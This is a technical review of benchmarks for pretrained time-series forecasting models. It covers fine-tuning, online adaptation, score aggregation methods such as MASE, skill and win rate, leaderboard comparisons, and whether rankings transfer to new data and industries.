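iAmTime clearly uses the examples, because wrong ones made its forecasts much worse. But correct examples barely helped. They lowered the remaining error by about 1% on fev-bench and raised it by about 1% on GIFT-Eval. They made no difference on fev-bench tasks with covariates, whereas the covariates cut Chronos-2's remaining error by about 10%. A version of iAmTime trained without any examples forecast slightly better overall.

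Examples mattered far more when they showed the model what kind of task it had. iAmTime sorted series into the right class 81% of the time with examples and 21% without. So there is good evidence that it can switch to a new task, but little evidence that examples help it forecast under new conditions. However, the benchmark tasks were not chosen to test changed conditions. A more direct test would use series whose promotions had just moved to another weekday, with examples from after the move.

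### Fine-tuning on few or many observations

*TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained forecasters zero-shot, after fine-tuning on 5% of the training data, and after fine-tuning on all of it. It tested early models, such as the first versions of Chronos and TimesFM, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The following counts come from comparing its published squared errors in the zero-shot and 5% settings on 14 datasets.

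| Model | Better after 5% | Unchanged | Worse after 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Timer | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| TTM | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| ROSE | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| TimesFM | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Chronos | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Moirai | 0 | 12 | 2 |

UniTS improved on every dataset after fine-tuning, but it had started with some of the largest errors. TimesFM's error on wind power data rose from 1.6 to 21.2. Li and colleagues suggest that a single dataset may be too small and uniform to fine-tune a large model well.

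The training procedure probably matters too. Timer did worse with all the training data than with 5% of it on 11 of the 14 datasets, and more data from the same source should not normally hurt that often. Many of the results for Chronos and Moirai are identical to three decimals before and after fine-tuning, so the training may have changed those models very little. Plotting error against the amount of training data helps expose such problems. If the error rises as data are added, the tester should try other training settings before concluding that the model can't adapt.

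The limit of "5% of the data" is also less strict than it sounds. Li and colleagues gave each model the full validation set during fine-tuning. For datasets split 60/20/20, that set is 20% of all the data, while 5% of the training set is 3%. They also chose the 5% as windows spread evenly over the training period. Each window covers at least 192 steps, so if the original training windows start one step apart, as is usual, every twentieth window still covers almost every observation.

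Two months after a change, a bakery has only the latest two months of relevant data to fine-tune on. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of fine-tuning windows matters on one set of electricity transformer data. Timer's squared error was 0.286 with evenly spread windows, 0.334 with the latest windows and 0.536 with the earliest. A test of how well a model adapts after a change should take its fine-tuning data from the period just after the change, and measure the amount of data in observations rather than windows.

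As a control, they also fine-tuned copies that started from random parameters. On a second transformer dataset, Timer's error was 0.295 with its pretrained parameters and 0.382 with random ones. Comparing the two shows how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining and how much a new model could learn from the same few observations.

Newer results are mixed on whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. It clearly helped Chronos-2 in the CaFE experiment but barely improved typical accuracy in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, and *SWIFT* notes that it can make Chronos-2 less accurate on some datasets.

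### SimpleTimeBench

On real data, nobody knows how much of a model's error was avoidable. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SimpleTimeBench, which is built from 28 simple processes whose best possible forecast is known.

| Group | Processes | Example | Ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trends | 4 | Exponential growth | Exact continuation |
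| Repeating cycles | 6 | Square wave | Exact or nearly exact continuation |
| Changing cycles | 3 | Wave that speeds up | Exact continuation |
| Pure noise | 9 | Independent normal values | Constant average or median, with the right range |
| Random walks and shocks | 6 | Random walk | For a random walk, the latest value with a widening range |

The model gets 208 values and forecasts the next 48. Each process comes in three versions: the series alone, the series with an unrelated one, and the series with a leading copy. The leading copy runs 48 steps ahead of the target, so it contains every value the model has to forecast, even for a random walk.

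Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto zero-shot. Chronos-2 did best and was almost exact on many of the patterns. Its error on straight lines was about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average. On exponential growth, its error was 63% lower than from repeating the latest value, but the actual series changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecast. On waves that speed up, its error was 6% higher than from forecasting the historical average.

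All three models also tended to forecast too close to the historical average. On trends and cycles, Chronos-2 erred towards that average at 69% of steps, Toto at 66% and Moirai at 80%. An unbiased model would do so at 50% of steps. These figures don't reflect the size of the errors. On straight lines, for example, Chronos-2 erred towards the average at 98% of steps, but its errors were negligible.

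The most surprising failure was that the leading copy made an exact forecast of random walks possible, yet adding it only lowered Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of repeating the latest value. Moirai's relative error rose from 1.07 to 5.06, and Toto's rose almost as much, but an unrelated second series raised both models' errors nearly as much. On series that stay constant and then jump, Moirai and Toto had exactly the same relative errors, 2.07 with an unrelated series and 2.25 with the leading copy. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the test may have supplied or scored the series incorrectly. Chronos-2's result doesn't have this problem.

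Chronos-2 reproduced the target's values almost perfectly when given them as a covariate known for the forecast period, with no lag. When there is a lag, the model seems unable to work it out, but a user who knows the lag can shift the covariate beforehand.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues found the same weakness in data from the Delaware River, where changes in flow take about 14 hours to travel the 100 miles between two gauges. Adding readings from the upstream gauge cut Chronos-2's error by 5.9%, from 7.16 to 6.74. It cut the error of DLinear, a model with 840 parameters trained on the river data, by 24%, from 8.82 to 6.69, which left the two models almost equally accurate. In a second test, the covariate was Nvidia's actual share price 16 days ahead. DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

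### What fine-tuning repaired and harmed

The researchers then fine-tuned Chronos-2 in four experiments to test whether these failures were permanent. They used up to 100,000 series per process, far more than most users have.

Training on the four fixed trends reduced the bias on exponential growth by 26% and kept forecasts of the other three accurate. Training on exponential growth alone improved three measures by more than 50%, so input normalization does not prevent the model from learning this trend.

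In the third experiment, the model was trained on noise and random processes with leading copies. Its error relative to the error from repeating the latest value fell for 13 of the 15 processes and rose for the other two.

| Process, with leading copy | Relative error before | Relative error after |
|---|---|---|
| Binary noise | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Normal noise | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Random walk | 1.02 | 0.77 |
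| Isolated impulses | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Cauchy noise, which has extreme outliers | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The leading copy made zero error possible, but even the improved errors are far from zero. For normal noise, the absolute error fell by 28% while the average percentage error more than quadrupled. The absolute error is the better guide here because percentage errors become huge when the actual value is near zero.

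Ghoroghchian and colleagues finally trained one copy on everything. The median improvement was only 4.6% in percentage error and 1.4% in relative error. The model improved on some patterns but got worse on others, and it still made little use of the leading copies. They suspect that Chronos-2's architecture can't hold all these patterns at once. That is possible, since the model had nearly stopped improving during training, but they used one learning rate throughout and acknowledge that other training methods might do better. The result gives buyers a reason to retest a fine-tuned model on every pattern it has to handle, including those it already forecast well.

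### Updating as outcomes arrive

An online method keeps adjusting the forecasts as new outcomes come in. *Unmix Drift* (2026) points out that the forecast horizon delays this feedback. Suppose a baker forecasts 28 days of sales every Sunday. The forecast made on 3 May covers 4 to 31 May, so the baker can't score all of it until the evening of 31 May. If a test lets the model learn from all 28 days before it makes the next forecast on 10 May, the model uses three weeks of future sales.

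*Act Now* (2024) found that earlier online methods had trained on such unseen values, and that online updating could make forecasts worse once this leak was removed. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identified two further problems in recent methods. COSA updates on a batch of forecasts using outcomes that can overlap with the period the next batch must forecast. TAFAS updates after the first outcomes arrive, then rewrites the rest of the forecast. In the bakery, that would mean revising the 3 May forecast on 10 May and still scoring it as the forecast from 3 May. The revision uses no future sales, but the baker did not have it on 3 May. It is fairer to compare the revision with a new forecast made on 10 May, with the new sales as ordinary input. Wang and colleagues found that these new forecasts were generally more accurate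 than the rewritten ones.

They therefore allow updates only on forecasts whose whole horizon has passed. On hourly transformer data, they compared this strict rule with the original TAFAS procedure for five forecasters and four horizons. The original had the lower error in 13 of the 20 cases, usually by less than 1%. The largest gap was for iTransformer, a neural network, at 720 hours ahead. Its squared error was 0.701 without adaptation, 0.659 with the original procedure and 0.676 under the strict rule, so about 40% of the original procedure's apparent gain came from its looser update rule. The strict rule also delays adaptation, because a model that forecasts 720 hours ahead has to wait at least 30 days for its first update.

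Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Context of Errors*, tested online adaptation on newer pretrained forecasters. Their method, ORCA, never changes the forecaster, so it would also work with a model that users can reach only through a paid service:

1. The pretrained model makes its forecast.
2. A small linear model estimates the error of that forecast from the recent history and the forecast itself, and corrects it.
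3. A weighting step mixes the corrected and original forecasts according to their recent errors.
4. Once per horizon, the linear model trains again on past forecasts.

Across five forecasters and eight datasets, ORCA reduced the squared error by 6.3% on average, or about 3% when the error is measured in the units of the data. The error fell in 90% of the 40 combinations, and the changes ranged from a 21.2% reduction to a 3.3% increase. For forecasts 96 steps ahead, each retraining took two to four seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

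The linear model trains only on forecasts whose full horizon has been observed, so it satisfies the strict rule. It is less clear whether the weighting step does. Its formula uses the errors from the previous step, but a 336-step forecast made one step ago has only one known outcome. If the formula used that forecast's full error, it would include up to 335 future values. In a comparison on six datasets, ORCA reduced the error by 6.5% with the weighting step and 5.2% without it, so about four fifths of the gain does not depend on that step.

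Part of the gain may come from extra history, because the linear model learned from up to 3,000 past forecasts while the pretrained models got only the last 520 steps as input. A fairer control would give the pretrained models a longer history too. Dai and colleagues found steady improvement on ordinary data but left abrupt structural shifts to future work, so their results provide little evidence about recovery after a rival opens.

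Other methods avoid the delay by learning from the inputs alone. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026), for example, adjusts a few parameters so that slightly altered copies of the same history give similar forecasts. Bishi and colleagues tried a related method on the weekend traffic that Chronos-2 forecast badly, predicting that it would remove at least 10% of the weekend damage. The method lowered the model's loss by 13.1% on weekdays but raised it by 8.3% on weekends, and the average weekend error grew from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles per 15 minutes. The method had learned its starting values only from weekdays, and its updates used no weekend outcomes.

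To find out what was missing, they trained a separate traffic model, Graph WaveNet, with and without weekend data, keeping the total amount of data equal. Its weekend error was 29.3 when trained only on weekdays and 15.4 when weekends were included. Without such a model, the best remedy was to use Chronos-2 on weekdays and a historical average on weekends, which lowered the weekend error to 21.6.

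## Combining scores from unlike datasets

A test suite gives each model one error per task, in the units of that task's data. A model might miss national electricity demand by 500 megawatts and a bakery's sales by 30 bagels. The average of 500 and 30 has no meaning, and halving the bakery error would barely change it. Suite builders therefore remove the units and compare each model with a baseline before averaging. Each of these steps favours some kinds of forecast over others.

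### Scaling the error within a task

For point forecasts, the usual measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = mean of |y_t − f_t| over the forecast period / mean of |y_t − y_(t−m)| over the history

Here y_t is the actual value, f_t is the forecast and m is the length of the cycle, such as 7 for daily sales with a weekly pattern. If the bakery's sales differ from those a week earlier by an average of 40 bagels and the model misses by an average of 30, its MASE is 0.75. A dataset's MASE is the average over its series, so a small shop counts as much as a large one. MASE rewards a forecast of the median, because the median has the lowest average absolute error. It becomes useless when a series hardly changes, since the denominator is then close to zero. Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in fev-bench.

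For probabilistic forecasts, fev-bench uses the scaled quantile loss (SQL). It has the same denominator, but replaces the absolute error with a loss for each forecast f of a quantile q:

loss = 2q × (y − f) if y is above f, and 2(1 − q) × (f − y) if y is below f

SQL averages this loss over the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%. Suppose the forecast for the 90% quantile is 600 bagels. The loss is 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 180 if customers want 700, but 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20 if they want 500. The average loss for this quantile is therefore lowest when sales exceed the forecast one day in ten. A model that gives the same number for all nine quantiles has an SQL equal to its MASE.

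fev-bench also reports a weighted quantile loss, which adds up the losses of all series in a task and divides by their total sales. If errors grow in proportion to sales, a shop that sells 1,000 bagels a day counts 100 times as much as one that sells 10. This suits a chain that orders flour centrally, but a terrible forecast for a small shop will hardly show.

### Averaging over tasks

Some tasks are harder than others, so the suites next divide each score by the seasonal naive forecast's score to get a relative error, r. MASE divides by the baseline's error in the past, while r divides by its error in the test period. If the bakery's sales become more erratic and the seasonal naive forecast misses by 50 bagels in the test weeks, the model's MASE is still 0.75 but its relative error is 30/50 = 0.60.

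The skill score summarizes the relative errors on R tasks with a geometric mean:

skill = 1 − (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_R)^(1/R)

A skill score of 0 means the model performs as well as the baseline. With the geometric mean, halving the error on one dataset cancels out doubling it on another, so relative errors of 0.5 and 2 average to 1. Their arithmetic mean would be 1.25.

The geometric mean also gives the same ranking whichever baseline is used. Suppose model A has errors of 10 and 20 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 20 and 10. If the baseline's errors are 10 and 20, the arithmetic mean of the relative errors is 1.00 for A and 1.25 for B. If the baseline's errors are 20 and 10, the means are 1.25 for A and 1.00 for B, so the ranking reverses. The geometric mean is 1.00 for both models with either baseline.

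The win rate ignores the size of the errors and counts how often a model beats another model on the same task:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Win rate measures how often a model beats the others, regardless of the margin. Shchur and colleagues prove that it ranks models in the same order as average rank does and, if every model runs on every task, as Elo ratings do. A leaderboard that shows all three therefore repeats the same evidence. For example, Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4% among 21 models is equivalent to an average rank of 2.7.

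### Two models with the same skill

The following invented relative errors show what these summaries can hide.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.048 | 0.80 |

Models A and B both have a skill of 20%. B beats A on two datasets, ties on one and loses on one, so its win rate over A is 2.5/4 = 62.5%, counting the tie as half a win. Despite these scores, B's error on dataset 4 is twice that of the baseline, which copies last week's figures, so a user with similar data would get better forecasts from the baseline.

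The win rate also depends on which other models are included in the comparison. Suppose the tester adds the seasonal naive forecast and another model with a relative error of 0.90 on every dataset. A beats both on all four datasets, and B beats both on three. A's average win rate becomes (37.5 + 100 + 100)/3 = 79.2% and B's becomes (62.5 + 75 + 75)/3 = 70.8%. A now ranks above B, although neither model's forecasts have changed.

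fev-bench makes extreme failures even harder to see, because it limits every relative error to between 0.01 and 100. The limit stops a single absurd forecast from deciding the whole ranking. But take a model with a relative error of 0.80 on 99 tasks and 100 on the last. Its skill is 16% instead of 20%, which looks like a slightly weaker model. If its error on the last task were 10,000 times the baseline's, the skill would still be 16%.

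### The paired bootstrap in fev-bench

fev-bench has 100 tasks built from 96 datasets, two thirds of them from energy, retail and cloud computing. The rest cover economics, health care, mobility and nature. Covariates are available in 46 tasks. Researchers had rarely or never used 40 of the datasets to test pretrained forecasters.

To check how far the results depend on this choice of tasks, Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap:

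1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute one model's skill and win rate against another on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Paired" means that each draw keeps both models' errors on a task together, so a draw with many hard tasks affects both models. If the range for one model's skill relative to the other includes zero, the suite doesn't show which is better.

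Four datasets can leave it unclear which of two models is more accurate. Model B's error is 0.625, 0.625, 1 and 2.56 times model A's on the four datasets. Drawing four datasets from these with replacement gives 256 equally likely draws. Across those draws, the 95% range for the geometric mean of the error ratios runs from 37.5% less error for B than for A to 80% more.

With 100 tasks, the ranges are much narrower. The table gives some of Shchur and colleagues' results. The win rates are for probabilistic forecasts.

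| Model | Win rate | Skill, probabilistic | Skill, point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% | 29.8% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| TFT (neural network) | 51.4% | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 34.4% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
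| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% | 2.3% |

Chronos-2's lead was statistically significant, but the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 was not, and their order reverses on point forecasts. The choice of measure matters more for lower-ranked models. CatBoost beats TFT on point forecasts but has much lower skill on probabilistic ones, so a buyer who needs only a single number per day could reasonably prefer CatBoost.

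AutoETS is a real example of a model like B. It won more of its comparisons than the seasonal naive forecast did, but its typical probabilistic error was 27% higher. Its point forecasts were slightly better than the seasonal naive ones, so most of the extra error probably came from forecast ranges that were badly wrong on some tasks.

The bootstrap ranges are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the tasks as independent. Fifteen of the cloud tasks come from one collection of monitoring data, and the Texas grid data appear four times, at different frequencies. A more cautious test would draw whole sources instead of single tasks. The bootstrap also reuses the same forecast windows, so it can't show whether a model would do as well on other dates.

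fev-bench's smaller version illustrates the effect of the mix. It contains 20 of the tasks, for developers who want quick results. Chronos-2 leads there too, but TabPFN-TS has the second-highest probabilistic skill, 47.6%, well ahead of TimesFM-2.5 (44.0%) and TiRex (43.4%). In the full suite, it comes fourth.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure called improvability, the gap between a model and the best model on each task. On fev-bench point forecasts, the average gap was 4.5% for Chronos-2 and 10.5% for the next best model. A low value means a model is rarely far behind the best available choice, which is closer to what a buyer worried about brittleness wants to know. But improvability is still an average, and it depends on which models are compared. This comparison did not include the newer models that now rank above Chronos-2.

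### The leaderboards in October 2026

*TimeRSI* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses public results from fev-bench and TIME, copied on 10 October 2026. TIME's figures are relative errors, so lower is better. Its probabilistic measure divides the quantile loss by the size of the actual values.

| Model | fev-bench skill, probabilistic | fev-bench skill, point | TIME error, probabilistic | TIME error, point |
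|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRSI | 51.2% | 40.6% | 0.528 | 0.630 |
| TimesFM-3 | 49.0% | 37.8% | 0.536 | 0.640 |
| ChakraTS | 48.1% | 36.9% | 0.537 | 0.639 |
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 0.556 | 0.662 |
| TiRex-2 | 45.5% | 33.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Toto-2.0 (largest version) | 44.4% | 32.5% | 0.539 | 0.642 |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 0.573 | 0.683 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 0.567 | 0.669 |

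Google Research's August 2026 announcement, *TimesFM-3*, describes the model as "significantly outperforming other forecasting models across major benchmarks". The model's errors are 3% to 4% lower than those of Chronos-2 on both fev-bench and TIME. Its lead over ChakraTS is under 2% on fev-bench, and it has no lead on TIME, where ChakraTS has a slightly lower point error. Liu and colleagues give no bootstrap ranges, so readers can't tell from the table which of these small gaps would hold for a different set of tasks.

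The seven leading pretrained forecasters on fev-bench rank in the same order under all four of its measures, but rankings can change between suites. Toto-2.0 is clearly behind Chronos-2 on fev-bench and clearly ahead of it on TIME. One likely reason is that Chronos-2 can use the covariates in fev-bench, while TIME has none. Each suite also has ties to one of these models. Amazon researchers developed both fev-bench and Chronos-2, and two of TIME's authors work at Datadog, which makes Toto. A buyer should therefore compare results from both suites.

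On GIFT-Eval, the leading model can change with the measure used. IBM Research reported that its FlowState-r1.1 led on MASE while another of its models, PatchTST-FM-r1, led on the probabilistic score. The FlowState claim covers only "non-agentic, zero-shot, replicable models without data leakage", so the leader also depends on which entries are counted.

In the top entry, TimeRSI, a coding agent writes and tests forecasting code around an unchanged TimesFM-3, separately for each task. It lowered TimesFM-3's average point error on TIME by 1.5%. Most of that gain comes from one task, a monthly series of seasonal factors for American car production, on which the error fell by 69%. That improvement alone lowers the geometric mean over all 98 tasks by 1.2%, and the gain on the other 97 is only about 0.3%. A geometric mean can therefore make a large gain on one unusual series look like a general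 improvement, and it can also hide one bad failure. On fev-bench, the error fell by about 4.5%, and no single task of this kind could explain the whole gain.

### Failed runs

Models sometimes fail to produce a forecast. In fev-bench, the statistical ensemble exceeded the six-hour limit on four tasks, TabPFN-TS ran out of memory on one, and the neural network DeepAR failed during training on three. Shchur and colleagues replace each missing result with the seasonal naive forecast's score, which gives a relative error of 1.

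This keeps every model on the same set of tasks, but crashes lower a model's score only slightly. Suppose a model has a relative error of 0.60 on every task it completes and crashes on 4 of 100 tasks. Its skill is 38.8% instead of 40%. A bakery chain that used it would get no forecast for 4% of its planning problems, unless someone had set up a fallback.

Crashing can even improve a model's score. A model that finishes a task with three times the baseline's error gets a 3, but one that crashes on the same task gets a 1. A developer who suspects that a model will do badly on some data could therefore get a better score by making it stop there. Crashes also tend to happen on the longest and largest datasets, so a user with millions of records may see them far more often than they occur in the suite.

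Shchur and colleagues publish the number of failures beside each score, which the headline skill score doesn't show. Their counts apparently leave out a milder kind of failure. They used the seasonal naive forecast for windows with too little history to train a neural network, yet TFT shows no failures. A test of brittleness should list both kinds of failure and the datasets on which they happened. If users will have a fallback, the tester should score the model together with that fallback, including the time it takes to notice a failure.

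### Counting tasks or series

Qiao and colleagues score TIME with the method that Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) used for GIFT-Eval, dividing each model's error by the seasonal naive forecast's error and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. For the overall ranking, they first average the errors within each task, so every task counts once, while for the results by pattern they compute a ratio for every series, so every series counts once. The two approaches can rank different models first, as an invented example shows.

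| | Dataset 1 (1 series) | Dataset 2 (9 series) | Each dataset counts once | Each series counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Model D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

In TIME, combining scores by series gives the cloud server data a very different weight from combining them by task, because these data supply most of the series but only 3 of the 98 tasks. Even so, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 usually stayed in the first two places at both levels, while Moirai-2.0, TiRex and Toto exchanged the next three.

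Giving every task equal weight also distorts the results. TIME tests 24 of its datasets at three horizons and the other 26 at one, so each of the 24 has three times the weight. Most of the economic data are in the group of 26. fev-bench avoids this by using one horizon per dataset, but it has more tasks from some fields and frequencies than others. When Shchur and colleagues gave every field or every frequency the same total weight, the top three models kept their order, but some lower-ranked models changed places. With equal weight for each frequency, which gives monthly and yearly data more influence, the statistical ensemble overtook TFT, its win rate rising from 45.5% to 52.7% while TFT's fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

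Whether to weight each series or each dataset equally probably depends on the user. A cloud company that will make forecasts for thousands of similar machines should weight by series, preferably using its own. A buyer who wants to know how a model will do on the next unfamiliar dataset should weight by dataset.

### A good score without the spikes

A model can also score well on a single series while missing the part that matters. Qiao and colleagues show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that misses every spike in a series but has a MASE of 0.662. They observe that pretrained forecasters tend to produce nearly flat forecasts for highly variable series, and that these forecasts can get competitive scores.

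Suppose a shop sells ten units of a spare part on a random 30% of days and none on the others. A forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. A forecast of 3 units, the true average, has an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 units. Because MASE is based on absolute error, the zero forecast gets the better score, even though following it would leave the shop with no stock.

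*When, Not How Much* (Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether pretrained forecasters can predict when activity is likely in sparse data. It used five datasets of purchases, shop sales, taxi pickups and web page views. Each of 12 models forecast 64 steps, which the researchers ranked by forecast size to see whether the steps with activity came first. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, no model beat a simple reference, such as the usual activity for that weekday, by more than 0.031.

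Much of this failure comes from reporting the median, which is zero whenever an event has a probability below 50%. The median forecast is therefore the same for a day with a 1% chance of a sale as for one with a 49% chance. When Schoess and von Wangenheim averaged each model's quantiles instead, the rankings improved for most of the models that report a median. They also trained simple classifiers on the internal features of six models, which did better than the model's own point forecast in 29 of 30 cases. So the models' internal features contained some information about timing that their point forecasts left out.

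If nothing in the history predicts when a spike will come, a flat median is the best possible point forecast, and the model can show the risk only in its upper quantiles. The MASE of 0.662 doesn't show whether a flat forecast was justified or the model missed spikes it could have predicted. To find out, a tester can look at plots, as Qiao and colleagues recommend, and score the upper quantiles separately in the periods with spikes. Overall averages are unlikely to reveal missed spikes, because sparse data are a minority in the suites. Schoess and von Wangenheim found that only 24% of GIFT-Eval's forecast windows are at least 40% zeros.

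### What a brittleness test should add

Skill and win rate are reasonable measures for choosing a model that does well on average. To find where a model fails, a tester needs at least four more measures, three of which distinguish model A from model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 20% | 20% |
| Worst relative error | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Share of datasets worse than the baseline | 0% | 25% |
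| Range of relative errors | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 2.05 |

In a large suite, the worst single task may be a fluke, so it is better to report the worst group of similar tasks. An average can hide a weak group. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on altered series, Toto-2.0's relative errors at long horizons had a geometric mean of about 0.93 across the eight features, which looks like a modest improvement on the baseline. But on series with a strengthened trend, its relative error was 1.30. The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, because the worst of many small groups will look bad by chance.

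The share of tasks on which the model does worse than the baseline shows how often a free method would have been the better choice for a buyer. This share should include tasks on which the model crashes. To show the spread, testers with a large suite can report the 10th and 90th percentiles of relative error across tasks. They can also report how much skill changes when they leave out the most influential task, which would have shown how much of TimeRSI's gain on TIME came from car production.

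The fourth figure is calibration, or how often outcomes fall inside the forecast ranges. Poor calibration raises SQL only slightly. Suppose the bakery's demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 500 bagels and a standard deviation of 80, but the model's quantiles assume a standard deviation of 64. Its 80% range runs from 418 to 582 instead of 397 to 603, so it contains the actual demand on only 69% of days. Yet its expected SQL is only about 1% higher than it would be with the correct standard deviation, a difference smaller than most gaps on the leaderboards. A baker who stocked up to the model's 90% quantile would run out on 15% of days instead of 10%.

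## What the results say about performance in use

A baker who buys the top model on a leaderboard assumes that a ranking based on other people's past data will hold for the bakery's future sales. The most direct test would be to follow many organizations after they adopt a model and compare its errors there with its earlier scores. Researchers have mostly relied instead on datasets that played no part in choosing the model, data from later dates, and data from a single industry.

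### Choosing a model for unseen datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested whether suite results can be used to choose a good model for data outside the suite. They set aside all the datasets from one source, ranked the models on the remaining datasets and took the top three. Then they ran the models on unaltered windows from that source, using windows that clearly showed one of CaFE's eight features, such as a trend. The choice succeeded if the top three included the model with the lowest error on those windows. Repeating this across GIFT-Eval and fev-bench gave 211 cases.

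| Basis for choosing the top three | Successes | Share of 211 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error on the original data | 138 | 65.4% |
| Error on series with the feature strengthened | 140 | 66.4% |
| Response error for the feature | 145 | 68.7% |

An ordinary overall score therefore has some predictive value. Three methods drawn at random from the 11 in the study would include the best one 27% of the time, or 43% of the time if both the draw and the possible winners were limited to the seven pretrained forecasters. But in about a third of cases the best model was not among the three recommended. The measure also treats every miss the same, however much worse the recommended models were than the best one.

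The response score added only seven successes, or 3.3 percentage points. It gained 11 cases across six features and lost four on trend and intermittency. Even if the two scores disagreed in only those 15 cases, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements modest and conclude that one feature or one measure is not enough to choose a model reliably. On trend, where a straight line had the best response but the worst forecasts, the ordinary score succeeded in 25 of 39 cases and the response score in 22.

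### How quickly results age

A suite's datasets may be years older than the data the model will be used on. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from language models. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 models on 12 datasets of dated examples, including patents, court opinions and medical abstracts. They then tried to predict each model's score in the next year or month from its earlier scores.

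Compared with the usual practice of pooling all the examples into one average, using only the latest year's score reduced the prediction error by about a third, and using only the latest month's score reduced it by about a fifth. Scores became steadily less useful as they got older. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the known score was 12 months old instead of one month old.

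Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on recent scientific citations than on older ones, but better on recent news questions than on older ones. In a related experiment, Thomas and colleagues trained small language models, each on web text from a single year. The models did worse the further the test year was from the training year, and their performance fell more when the test year came later.

A more accurate prediction of the score does not always lead to a better choice of model, as this made-up example shows, with errors measured in bagels per day.

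| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Model B | 28 | 31 | 34 | 37 |

At the end of 2025, the three-year average underestimates each model's 2026 error by 6 bagels, and the latest year's figure underestimates it by 3. Both lead to choosing model A, because the two models got worse together. In Thomas and colleagues' monthly data, the latest score likewise predicted the level of performance better but did not help to choose the best model. In the yearly data, methods that took dates into account roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

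These effects may differ in size for forecasting models. A language model relies partly on knowledge that gets older every year, while a forecasting model receives recent sales as input, so the forecasting model's scores may worsen more slowly. Pretrained forecasting models kept their lead on most of the data in the January 2026 hold-out. Still, suite builders could easily report scores by year as well as by domain, so buyers could see whether a model's error had been rising.

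### Whether general rankings hold within one industry

General benchmark suites usually treat energy as one domain, although a household's electricity use and a country's wind power have little in common. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) divided energy data into nine categories and tested six pretrained forecasters on 54 datasets, predicting one to three days ahead. It compared them with XGBoost and random forests tuned for each dataset. Both are tree-based methods that have done well in energy forecasting contests. The weather inputs were forecasts already available when each prediction was made.

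The table gives median errors as multiples of the average size of the actual values. "Best tree" is the best of three models: the random forest and two versions of XGBoost.

| Category | Best model | Its error | Chronos-2 with covariates | Best tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National and industrial load | Toto-2.0 | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Market prices | Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.456 |
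| Wind and solar power | TiRex-2 with covariates | 0.334 | 0.347 | 0.508 |
| Gas, coal and battery output | Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.406 |
| Grid flows | Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| Vehicle charging | FlowState | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.838 |
| Heat | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.892 |
| Household load | FlowState | 0.775 | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Balancing services | Toto-2.0 and TimesFM | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.55 |

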